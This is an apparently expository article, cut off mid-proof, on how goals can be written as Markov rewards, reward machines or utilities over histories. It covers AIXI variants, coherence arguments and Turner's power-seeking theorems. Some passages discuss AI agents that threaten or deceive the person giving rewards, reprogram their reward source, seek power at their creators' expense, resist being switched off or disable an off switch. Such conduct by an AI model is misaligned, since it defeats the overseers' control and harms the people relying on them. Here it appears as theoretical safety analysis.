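The goal "see a clean room at least once" can be written as a Markov reward. So can the history-based reward from the first section, which gave the robot 1 for each clean image it saw, provided it had never covered its lens.

| Goal | Step | r | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a clean room at least once | "clean" | 1 | 0 |
| | "dirty" | 0 | 1 |
| Collect clean images before covering the lens | Wait or scrub, then "clean" | 1 | 1 |
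| | Wait or scrub, then "dirty" | 0 | 1 |
| | Cover, then any image | 0 | 0 |

For the first goal, the history "dirty, clean, clean" has the value 0 + 1×1 + 1×0×1 = 1. The second clean image also has r = 1, but the discount of 0 on the first clean image removes it from the sum. No constant discount could do this, because the discount must be 0 on "clean", after which nothing matters, and positive on "dirty", after which the robot may still succeed.

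The discount partly replaces memory here. In the objective case, Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it. The robot would then receive 1 for its first clean image and 0 for every later one, so this signal depends on history. If the designer sends r and γ separately, both depend only on the latest step.

The goal "see a clean room exactly once" breaks the fifth axiom. The table shows how adding one more "clean" to the start of a history affects its utility.

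| History h | u(h) | u("clean" followed by h) |
|---|---|---|
| dirty | 0 | 1 |
| clean | 1 | 0 |
| clean, clean | 0 | 0 |

On its own, "clean" is better than "dirty", but after an earlier "clean" it is worse. The first two rows give 1 − 0 = γ(0 − 1), so the discount would have to be −1, which the axiom does not allow. Even allowing a negative discount would not work. The first and third histories both have a utility of 0, so r + γu(h) would be the same for both, but the last column requires 1 for the first and 0 for the third. Setting r = 1 and γ = −1 on "clean" would instead give the robot the goal of seeing an odd number of clean images.

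In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed a simpler condition called Memoryless, under which A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, this condition is equivalent to the fifth axiom with discounts that must be positive but may exceed 1. The two conditions differ when a discount is 0. The goal "at least once" satisfies the fifth axiom but not Memoryless, because after one clean image the robot is indifferent between continuations it would otherwise rank.

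### Goals stated over policies

An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), starts from the environment instead. A designer, Alice, knows the environment's states and wants an agent, Bob, to behave in a certain way. She can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found cases that no Markov reward can express.

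In their steady-state counterexample, the agent starts in the left of two states, and action a₂ keeps it there. Alice accepts only the policy that takes a₂ on the left and would take a₁ on the right. She rejects the policy that takes a₂ in both states, even though neither policy ever reaches the right state. The two policies produce the same experience, so every reward gives them the same value. Bowling and colleagues exclude Alice's preference from the start, because they rank policies only by the histories those policies produce. This restriction has a drawback, since a designer may reasonably care what a robot would do in a situation that never arises.

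The entailment counterexample also has two states. Alice wants the agent to take a₁ in one and a₂ in the other, but doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. Suppose the agent visits each state once whatever it does, and let x(a) and y(a) be the rewards for taking action a in the first and second states. The acceptable policies earn x(a₁) + y(a₂) and x(a₂) + y(a₁), and the unacceptable ones earn x(a₁) + y(a₁) and x(a₂) + y(a₂). The acceptable policies' returns have the same sum as the unacceptable policies' returns, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. In Bowling and colleagues' framework, Alice's preference violates the fifth axiom because the better action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first.

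For a similar reason, no reward at each step can express the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going left everywhere and going up everywhere are both optimal, so is any policy that mixes the two, such as going left in some states and up in others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the general rule for sets of optimal policies. Some reward makes exactly the policies in a set optimal if and only if the set consists of all policies that keep to a fixed list of allowed actions for each state.

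These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but using it requires knowing the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

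### Adding memory

The entailment task can be written as a reward at each step if the state records the agent's first action. So can "exactly once", if the robot remembers whether it has seen zero, one, or more clean images. A reward machine provides this kind of memory. It has a finite number of internal states, and at each step it outputs a reward and may move to another state. The machine for "exactly once" needs three internal states.

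| Clean images so far | Reward for "clean" | Next machine state after "clean" | Reward for "dirty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | One | 0 |
| One | −1 | More than one | 0 |
| More than one | 0 | More than one | 0 |

The machine stays in the same state after "dirty". Its rewards are the utility differences from earlier, but the robot now stores one of three labels instead of its whole history. The reward is Markov if each step includes both the image and the label. For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues suggest extending their result in this way, by letting the designer's states include a machine's memory.

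*Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. Larger machines can express rewards that depend on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot count without limit. It therefore cannot express "see more clean images than dirty ones" if runs can be of any length, since the difference between the two counts may grow without bound. "See as many clean images as possible" needs no memory, because a reward of 1 for each clean image adds up to the number seen.

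Standard reward machines also output fixed numbers, so they cannot represent rewards that vary at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to cover such rewards.

A reward machine that predicts every reward may still record too little for the agent to act well. In the sofa example from the first section, suppose the agent also needs a key to enter the locked room that contains the toilet. The smallest reward machine records only whether the agent has been to the toilet, because the reward depends on nothing else. In the corridor, an agent that relies on this machine cannot tell whether the door will open. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* adds a second machine that records whatever helps to predict the next observation, in this case whether the agent has the key.

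Preferences can depend on the past and still be consistent over time. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets the full history affect how an agent weighs time and risk, but requires the agent to agree with its future self once the next state is known. The robot with the "exactly once" goal can meet this requirement because it can plan from the start to avoid clean images after the first one. The fifth axiom is stricter because it also rules out preferences in which what the robot has already seen changes what it wants next.

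### Utilities over worlds and rewards over histories

The blog post *Utility versus Reward function* compares two agents. One maximises rewards that depend on its history, and the other maximises the expected utility of the world it is in. A world here covers everything that happens, including the agent's complete history. Both agents must choose actions based on their histories, because they have no other information from outside.

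If an agent knows how many steps it will take, goals stated as rewards and goals stated as utilities can be translated into each other. Rewards become a utility when each world is assigned the sum of the rewards in its history. A utility can be turned into rewards using any policy as a reference. The reward after each step is the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows the reference policy from then on. These rewards add up to the final expected utility minus the initial one, and the initial one is the same whichever policy the agent actually follows.

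Suppose a world has a utility of 1 if the floor is clean after three steps and 0 otherwise, and the robot waits, then covers its lens, then scrubs. The table shows the robot's rewards calculated with two reference policies, always waiting and always scrubbing.

| After | Chance of a clean floor if the robot then waits | Reward | Chance if the robot then scrubs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 7/8 | – |
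| Wait | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | −1/8 |
| Cover | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Scrub | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1/2 | | −3/8 |

The totals differ by 7/8 in this run and in any other, so both rewards rank policies the same way. Each is a function of the history, although the goal concerns a floor the robot can no longer see. But the rewards depend on the robot's beliefs about the room as well as on its goal. If it believed scrubbing worked 90% of the time, the unseen scrub would earn 0.9 in the first reward column instead of 0.5. Bowling and colleagues' utilities contain no such beliefs, because they apply directly to histories. The post adds that the equivalence is exact only if the agent calculates all its probabilities perfectly.

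The translation is less complete if the run may continue forever. Every bounded, discounted reward still has a matching bounded utility, but the post proves the converse only for utilities whose expected value eventually stops depending on what happens later. Its counterexample amounts to a robot whose utility is 1 if it never covers its lens and 0 if it ever does. If the reference policy is certain to cover the lens eventually, the expected utility is 0 at every step, so every reward is 0 and gives the robot no guidance.

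A reference policy that never covers the lens does better, since it gives a reward of −1 when the robot first covers the lens. With a constant discount γ below 1, however, the reward t steps away would have to be −1/γᵗ to keep its full weight, and this penalty grows without limit as t increases. No bounded reward would work, because discounting makes late events count for almost nothing, while this utility treats covering the lens after a million steps as just as bad as covering it at once.

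### Objections to the axioms

Adding memory can fix a violation of the fifth axiom, but not of the first four. If a preference violates any of those four, no utility over histories has an expected value that matches it, so a sum of rewards cannot represent it either. Much of the criticism of the reward hypothesis concerns two of these four axioms, completeness and independence.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether all goals satisfy completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that some things may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. This differs from indifference, because a person who is indifferent between the walk and breakfast will choose the walk if it comes with a small bonus, while a person who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose. Abel,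 Ho and Harutyunyan do not recommend giving up rewards, but they want researchers to know what assumptions come with using rewards and to consider other ways of describing goals.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Hadi reports a discussion of these arguments after a talk by Abel. Alison Gopnik brought up Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose duty to his family and drive to paint may not fit on one scale. Michael DeWeese replied that the brain has a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as walking on a beach and eating an apple. He thought apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts of a limited brain. A common currency would support completeness for whatever the brain's reward machinery computes, but it would not show that a designer's considered values, which an objective reward is meant to convey, are complete.

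Independence rules out some attitudes to risk. Suppose the robot's designer scores a policy by its expected number of clean images minus three times the variance of that number. Two clean images for certain score 2 and one for certain scores 1, so the designer prefers two. Suppose a fair coin flip then decides whether the robot gets the chosen option or just one clean image. The first option becomes an even chance of two or one, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while the second is still one image for certain and scores 1. The designer now prefers the second option, which violates independence.

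Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is high enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which makes the total always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding memory. Memory makes this policy available, and a utility of 1 for a total of exactly 1 would make it optimal. Even together, they do not reproduce the designer's full ranking of policies, because that ranking also violates independence.

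They defend independence with a weaker principle that follows from it, that which continuation of a history is better should not depend on histories that could have happened but did not. Goals that limit the expected value of some quantity can violate even this principle. For example, a robot with a limit on its average energy use could be allowed to use a lot of energy cleaning today because a low-energy day had been equally likely, even though it did not happen.

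A designer who wants such goals can use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. That includes the entailment task. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom.

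### Agents that construct their own states

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different objection. The usual theory of partial observability assumes that a complete state exists and that the agent merely lacks information about it. They start instead from an agent that has to construct its own state, partly by rearranging its surroundings. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease from a paper by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers. Otto keeps a museum's address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They also cite expert Tetris players, who rotate pieces on the screen instead of in their heads.

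Writing down an address earns no reward at the time. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that standard learning methods have trouble discovering its value, because they treat the effects of missing memory as noise. They conclude that without a Markov state, maximising reward is not enough for learning intelligent behaviour. The agent also needs a drive towards coherence, meaning a good fit between itself and its environment. They propose to represent what the environment presents and what the agent values as complex numbers, φ and w, whose product is

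w*φ = |w||φ|[cos(θ_φ − θ_w) + i sin(θ_φ − θ_w)],

where w* is the complex conjugate of w, and θ_φ and θ_w are the angles of the two numbers. When the angles match, the imaginary part disappears and the real part is as large as it can be. They interpret the imaginary part as a measure of how confused the agent is. The paper leaves the full technical development to later work, and it contains no experiments.

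The argument is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which concerns whether a reward can express a goal, not whether an agent can learn from it. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that writing notes may, and should, end up maximising reward. They support their view by noting that deep reinforcement learning often uses extra objectives to help the agent form useful representations. But this could also show that a limited learner benefits from extra rewards, as the simulated bird hunting for worms did in the previous section.

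Their examples suggest another place to keep the memory that some goals need. The robot could chalk a mark on the wall after its first clean image and another after its second. Its latest image would then show how many clean images it has seen, up to two, and a reward computed from that image alone could express "exactly once". Unlike the label in a reward machine, the marks are part of the room, so the robot could wipe them off and earn 1 again for its next clean image.

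## What changes when the agent values whole histories?

A designer who gives each of the robot's complete histories a single value can easily express the goal of seeing a clean room exactly once. If the designer can give any value to any history, they can also express much stranger goals, including some that no one would recognise as goals. Much of the theory of utility functions over histories concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI originally maximised a sum of rewards, which later authors replaced with a utility function of this kind.

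### AIXI and its reward

AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with an environment, and each percept contains an observation and a reward. It does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each such hypothesis ν has the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI predicts with ξ, the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses, and follows the policy π with the highest value

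V = Σₜ Σ_h γₜ rₜ ξ^π(h).

The inner sum covers all histories h of length t, rₜ is the last reward in h, and ξ^π(h) is the probability of h if the agent follows π. The discounts γₜ have a finite sum. No real computer could do this calculation, so AIXI is a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a bad choice of language can give AIXI a lasting bias. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of weights that make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI may never correct a bad starting bias because it does not explore enough. According to the paper, an extra drive to explore can reduce the problem, as in Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents from the second section. Describing such agents requires a version of AIXI with a different goal.

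### One utility in place of the sum

In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Heinisch proposed a version of AIXI that values whole histories. At step k of a life of m steps, AIXI chooses the action that maximizes the expected sum of rewards rₖ + … + rₘ. Heinisch replaced this sum with U(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ), a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations.

In her argument against rewards, a man called Bob rewards the agent by pushing a button. A clever enough agent could threaten or deceive Bob instead of doing what he wants. If a box computes the reward and shows it on a screen, the agent could reprogram the box. In both cases, the agent maximizes the reward regardless of what it was meant to measure. A utility function could instead refer to patterns in the agent's history that the designer values.

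The old goal is a special case of the new one, because U can add up the rewards in the percepts. Heinisch concludes that her approach is strictly safer but also strictly harder, since the designer must know the utility function in advance. But because U can be the old sum of rewards, the approach is only as safe as the function the designer chooses. A reader of the post also objected that the machine still has only sensory data to distinguish real utility from apparent utility.

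Replacing the sum also changes how large the values can be. AIXI's rewards have upper and lower limits because there are only finitely many possible percepts. If the agent's life is finite, U needs no separate limit, because there are only finitely many histories and so the expected utility is always finite. In a larger setting, where the hypotheses include all computable functions, de Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that the expected utility of every policy is undefined if the utility is unbounded. He describes one of the proof's assumptions as perhaps not so plausible.

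An expected utility can be undefined. Suppose hypothesis number n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the agent's utility under it is 2ⁿ when n is even and −2ⁿ when n is odd. Each hypothesis then contributes 1 or −1 to the expected utility, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 instead of converging.

The agent's utility function may also change before the history is complete. A reader of Heinisch's post illustrated this with an agent that sends two messages, each either A or B. Between the messages, a program replaces the agent's utility function.

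| Messages | Original utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the coming change sends A, because it expects to send A again. After its utility function changes, it sends B instead, and this sequence gives the worst result by its original function. Heinisch calls this kind of agent dynamically inconsistent. An agent that foresees the change but still judges by its original function starts with B. It sends B again under the new function, which gives a utility of 1 by the original function. A third kind of agent judges everything by the function it will have at the end, so it sends A and then B. Heinisch warns that this third agent would accept any change to a function that is easier to satisfy.

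### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the idea to histories that may continue forever. They want a more general class of agents partly because AIXI's drive for reward could lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give. The extension is difficult because some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them.

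Suppose that after some history, a hypothesis gives probability 1/4 to "clean" as the next observation and 1/4 to "dirty". The probabilities add up to only 1/2. A function whose probabilities may fall short in this way is a semimeasure, and the missing part is the semimeasure loss. For a history x, with the sum taken over every possible next symbol s, the loss is

L(x) = ν(x) − Σₛ ν(xs).

In one interpretation, the history ends here with probability 1/2, which researchers usually describe as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The designer has to assign a utility to histories that end early. If "clean" has utility 1 and "dirty" has utility 0, the expected utility in the example is 1/4 plus half the utility of an ended history.

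The other interpretation is that there will be a next observation, but the hypothesis does not say what it is. The missing 1/2 could belong to either observation, so the probability of "clean" could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. Wyeth and Hutter treat the semimeasure as a set of possible distributions and value a policy by the worst of them:

V = min over p of E_p[u],

where p ranges over all distributions that give every set of histories at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example, this pessimistic value is 1/4. The same number comes from a formula called the Choquet integral, which for a utility that is never negative is ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

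Giving each cut-off history the lowest utility that any continuation could have also produces the pessimistic value. Suppose the robot has seen "dirty, clean" when its hypothesis stops predicting. If its goal is to see a clean room at least once, the cut-off history is worth 1, because no continuation can undo the success. If its goal is to see a clean room exactly once, the history is worth 0, because a second clean image might follow. With the death interpretation, the designer could give the history a utility of 1 under either goal.

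Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the ordinary value of AIXI with an environment that has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount is γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always takes the risky action reaches its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the two policies are worth

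- always risky: Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ × 2 = 2/3
- always safe: Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × 1 = 1.

In these values, the end of the interaction counts as death, with no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the risky policy has a higher pessimistic value, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. The worst that can follow the loss is a reward of 1 at every later step. The expected reward at step t is then 2⁻ᵗ × 2 + (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) × 1 = 1 + 2⁻ᵗ, for a total of 4/3.

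| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always risky | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, with possible rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, with possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 |

The choice of interpretation can therefore change which policy is better. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations agree for an ordinary sum of discounted rewards, and the pessimistic value is AIXI's usual value.

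Under the death interpretation, the ranking of policies also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every reward in the example were 3 lower, the risky policy would be worth −1/3 and the safe one −2, because ending the interaction would spare the agent further negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal behaviour. The pessimistic values with two possible rewards would both fall by 3, to −5/3 for the risky policy and −2 for the safe one, and keep the same order.

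### When a best policy exists

An agent may have no best policy even when every infinite history has a well-defined utility. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, in which the agent receives a single reward the first time it takes action 1. The reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t, without discounting. Acting at step 2 earns 1/2 and acting at step 3 earns 2/3, so the agent always does better by waiting one more step, but it earns 0 if it waits forever.

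They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of any history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. The utility function in the example is not continuous, because an agent that has waited for a million steps may still end up with almost 1 or with 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because later rewards count for less and less. With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function has an optimal policy.

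Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. The previous section described a robot whose utility is 1 if it never covers its lens and 0 if it ever does. This function is not continuous, because the robot can still cover the lens after any finite number of steps, yet never covering it is optimal. But for a goal such as "from some point on, see only clean images", no finite part of the history affects whether the agent succeeds. Wyeth and Hutter warn that optimal policies for such goals are often undefined.

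A best policy may exist without being computable. For the pessimistic value, Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can at least approach the optimal value from below if it can approach the utility and the hypotheses' probabilities from below. The program produces better and better lower bounds, but it never establishes how close they are to the optimal value. This result does not hold in general for the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. As the program runs, its estimate of the probability that the history continues rises, and any negative rewards on those continuations lower its estimate of the value. The agent also cannot determine which of two actions is better from lower bounds alone, because the bound for either action may still rise.

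Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and not very deep. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss usually matches a real chance of death, but they say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One alternative is to ignore the programs that stop predicting and rescale the rest, although they see no single correct way to do this. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that the paper omits complete proofs and that any application to AI safety would come much later. He does not expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down.

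### A utility for every policy

If an agent can value histories in any way, then any policy that always chooses a definite action, however pointless, is optimal for some utility function. For a policy π, one such function gives 1 to every history in which each action is the one π would have taken, and 0 to every other history. Following π guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum. For example, a robot that twitches in a fixed pattern, regardless of what it sees, maximises a utility function of this kind.

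Giving a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with π can make deviating from π more rewarding than following it if runs can end early. Suppose a run lasts five steps unless the robot switches itself off, and π waits once and then switches off. Following π earns 2. Disobeying at the second step earns nothing for that step but leaves three more steps on which to agree with π, for a total of 4. Valuing the complete history avoids this problem because a single deviation makes the utility 0.

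Requiring a continuous utility does not rule out the construction either. If runs never end early, the designer can add 2⁻ᵗ to the utility for each step t at which the agent agrees with π. The total is continuous and reaches its maximum of 1 only if the agent agrees with π at every step.

The construction matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade it prefers. After three trades, a trader can leave it with the same fruit it started with and three cents less. To avoid such losses, the agent needs consistent preferences, and if it also satisfies the other axioms from the previous section, it maximises an expected utility. Some people conclude that a highly capable agent will pursue goals in the world, possibly at our expense.

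Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. If utilities may depend on whole histories, the agent with the fruit might prefer histories that contain circular trades, in which case it gets what it wants despite losing three cents. Shah's conclusion covers only what follows from consistency. He thinks people may well build goal-directed systems for other reasons, such as their usefulness.

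Vanessa Kosoy accepts that the claim "this agent maximises expected utility" is empty without further constraints. She interprets the original argument as conditional: if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. She adds that the claim has more content if the utility has to be an instrumental reward function, a restriction that a later section explains.

The comment that summarises Shah's reasoning calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* likewise accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but argues that pressure to be consistent still moves agents towards pursuing goals. Another reply is that training grades outcomes, so an agent that went round in circles would score badly and training would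 remove the habit. This is plausible for agents trained that way, but anyone who makes this reply concedes Shah's point, because their conclusion depends on how people train agents as well as on consistency.

### How many utilities favour keeping options open

Even if any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, one can still ask which behaviours most utility functions favour. Alexander Turner studied this for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. He found that the answer depends heavily on whether the utility function can have the agent's actions as an input.

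The room from the first section gives a small version of his argument. The robot's observations over three steps form one of four sequences. If it covers its lens at once, it is certain to see "clean, clean, clean". If it waits first, it can still guarantee any one of the other three, by covering the lens at the second step, at the third or not at all. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four sequences in 24 ways, each giving a different utility function. "Clean, clean, clean" has the highest utility in 6 of these functions and one of the other sequences does in 18, so three-quarters of them favour waiting over covering the lens at once. However, the designer of a cleaning robot is likely to choose one of the 6 that rank "clean, clean, clean" highest.

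In Turner's example, the agent sees a black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control. A 100 × 100 image then gives it 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, so 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories are still possible, compared with one after pixel 1. However one assigns utilities to observation histories, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 rearrangements of those utilities make pixel 2 at least as good as pixel 1.

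A 2 × 2 image allows a comparison between different kinds of goal. The table gives Turner's counts.

| What the goal depends on | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Rearrangements that favour pixel 2 or are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-only history | 1 | 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ | at least 4⁴⁹ in 4⁴⁹ + 1 |
| State | 1 | 16 | at least 16 in 17 |
| History of actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | no more than for pixel 1 |

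The second row is for a state-based reward when the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward, so only the final state matters. There are far fewer final states than histories. The figure of 16 counts every possible image, but each step flips exactly one pixel, so the agent can reach only half of them after 50 steps. With those 8 images, the same argument gives 8 in 9. The preference for staying alive is still much weaker than in the first row.

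In the last row, the preference disappears. A dead agent can still go through 4⁴⁹ sequences of actions, although they have no effect, and the utility function may assign each one a different value. Each history that begins with pixel 1 can therefore be paired with one that begins with pixel 2. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns any utility function that strictly favours staying alive into one that strictly favours dying. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a utility function of this kind will usually look like random twitching.

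These results assume a finite number of steps, deterministic observations and an agent that follows an optimal policy. They also count rearrangements, which gives a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely, and nobody chooses goals by assigning random values to 10¹⁹⁶ histories. In 2023, Turner himself called this work correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

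Some of the conclusions do not depend on perfect optimisation. Turner and Tadepalli consider a range of decision procedures, from optimal to random, and drop the assumption that the agent can see the whole state. They show that a tendency to seek power arises if a procedure is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much such theorems can establish about existential risk from AI.

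Chess provides a practical example of the same effect. Beal and Smith had a chess program evaluate positions with random numbers, so its goal had nothing to do with winning. Versions that searched more moves ahead still beat those that searched fewer. Having more available moves leads to more random numbers, and so to a higher maximum, so the deeper searches favored positions that kept their options open.

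### Narrowing the class of utilities

The most direct reply to the objection that utilities over histories are too permissive is to restrict what they can depend on. In the room, no utility over observation-only histories can make "always scrub" the only optimal policy. Scrubbing three times can produce any of the four observation sequences, and the robot can guarantee any one of them by waiting or covering its lens at the right time. Always scrubbing is therefore optimal only if all four sequences have the same utility, and then every policy is optimal.

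This restriction also excludes useful goals. Without a record of its actions, the robot cannot distinguish a clean floor from the photograph in the runs described in the first section. A designer might also want to give a utility of 0 to any history in which an agent disables its off switch, whatever happens afterwards. That requires a record of the agent's actions. The restriction is also easy to evade, because if each observation reports the agent's previous action, a utility over observation-only histories can do everything that a utility over full histories can.

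Another reply is to require the utility function to be simple. For most policies, the construction needs a long table of which action to take after each history, and no physical memory could hold such a table for a long life. Shah expects an agent that works from an explicitly stored utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function must be fairly short. Requiring simplicity makes arbitrary goals less common but doesn't rule them out. Some pointless policies, such as "always wait", also have short descriptions, and so does a utility function that rewards one particular action at one particular step.

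Requiring a Markov reward excludes more goals. Suppose the robot sees the same image whatever it does, its life never ends and its rewards have a constant discount below 1. After each step, it faces the same problem as at the start, so if waiting was a best first action, it is still a best action at every later step. No Markov reward can therefore make alternating between waiting and scrubbing better than both always waiting and always scrubbing, though a utility over histories can. The Markov form also excludes "see a clean room exactly once", even though that is an intelligible goal. A Markov reward can still make waiting forever optimal, for example by giving 1 for each wait.

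## What happens to partial observability when reward depends on observations?

After the robot in the first section covered its lens and scrubbed, it did not know whether the floor was clean. With the state-based reward, it also did not know whether it had earned 1 or 0. These uncertainties are separate, because a robot that scores its own images always knows its score, even if it is wrong about the floor. The table shows how the two uncertainties combine.

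| Setting | Does the agent know the state? | Does it know what it has earned? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | Yes | Yes |
| Partial observability, with an observation-based or history-based reward | No | Yes |
| Partial observability, with a state-based reward that the agent is not shown | No | No |
| Monitored MDP | Yes | Only sometimes |

### What the agent still has to find out

An agent that can calculate its past rewards must still predict its future ones, and these depend on what it will observe. Suppose r is a reward on histories, and V(h) is the return the agent can expect after history h. The value of taking action a is then

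Q(h, a) = Σₒ P(o|h, a) [r(hao) + γV(hao)],

where hao is the history extended by a and the next observation o. The agent can compute r(hao) for any history, but P(o|h, a) depends on the hidden state. To calculate it, the agent needs its belief state b(s|h), the probability it gives to each state s after history h:

P(o|h, a) = Σₛ b(s|h) P(o|s, a).

In *Leveraging Mutual Information for Asymmetric Learning under Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Dinh and colleagues use a task called Heaven-Hell as one of their tests. The goal is at the left or right end of a small grid, with a trap at the other end. The agent earns 1 at the goal and −1 at the trap, but it sees only its own location unless it visits a particular cell that reveals which side the goal is on. If the goal is equally likely to be on either side, guessing earns 0 on average, while an agent that visits that cell first can earn 1, ignoring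 discounting.

The reward in Heaven-Hell depends on the state. Suppose instead that a screen at each end displayed "heaven" or "hell", and the agent computed its reward from the screen. The reward would depend only on the latest observation, but the agent would still have to get the clue and remember it on the way to one of the ends.

Because the agent needs memory, the reward it can expect depends on more than the state. Two agents may be in the same cell, with the goal on the same side, when only one of them has read the clue. Baisero and Amato note that the state does not generally show whether an agent has gathered the information it needs. They prove that a value function of the state alone is generally ill-defined for an agent that acts on its history. The value function therefore has to take the history into account, even if the reward depends only on the state.

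Agents have difficulty learning to fetch a clue when the clue itself brings no reward or a penalty. Nguyen and colleagues trained agents in simulators that reveal the state only during training. They added a reward for each step that made the hidden part of the state easier to predict from the history. In a task called Sphinx, where reading the clue carries a penalty of 0.2, theirs was the only agent in the comparison that did well. The agent cannot compute this extra reward outside the simulator because it depends on the state as well as the history.

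### Turning a state-based reward into a history-based one

If an agent knows its state-based reward function but never sees the rewards, it can average over the states it might be in. This gives the history reward that the first section introduced:

R(h, a) = E[R(s, a) | h] = Σₛ b(s|h) R(s, a).

Replacing the original reward with this one leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. The proof has three steps.

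1. The policy chooses its action from the history alone. Once the history is known, the action therefore gives no further information about the state, and E[R(sₜ, aₜ) | hₜ, aₜ] = R(hₜ, aₜ).
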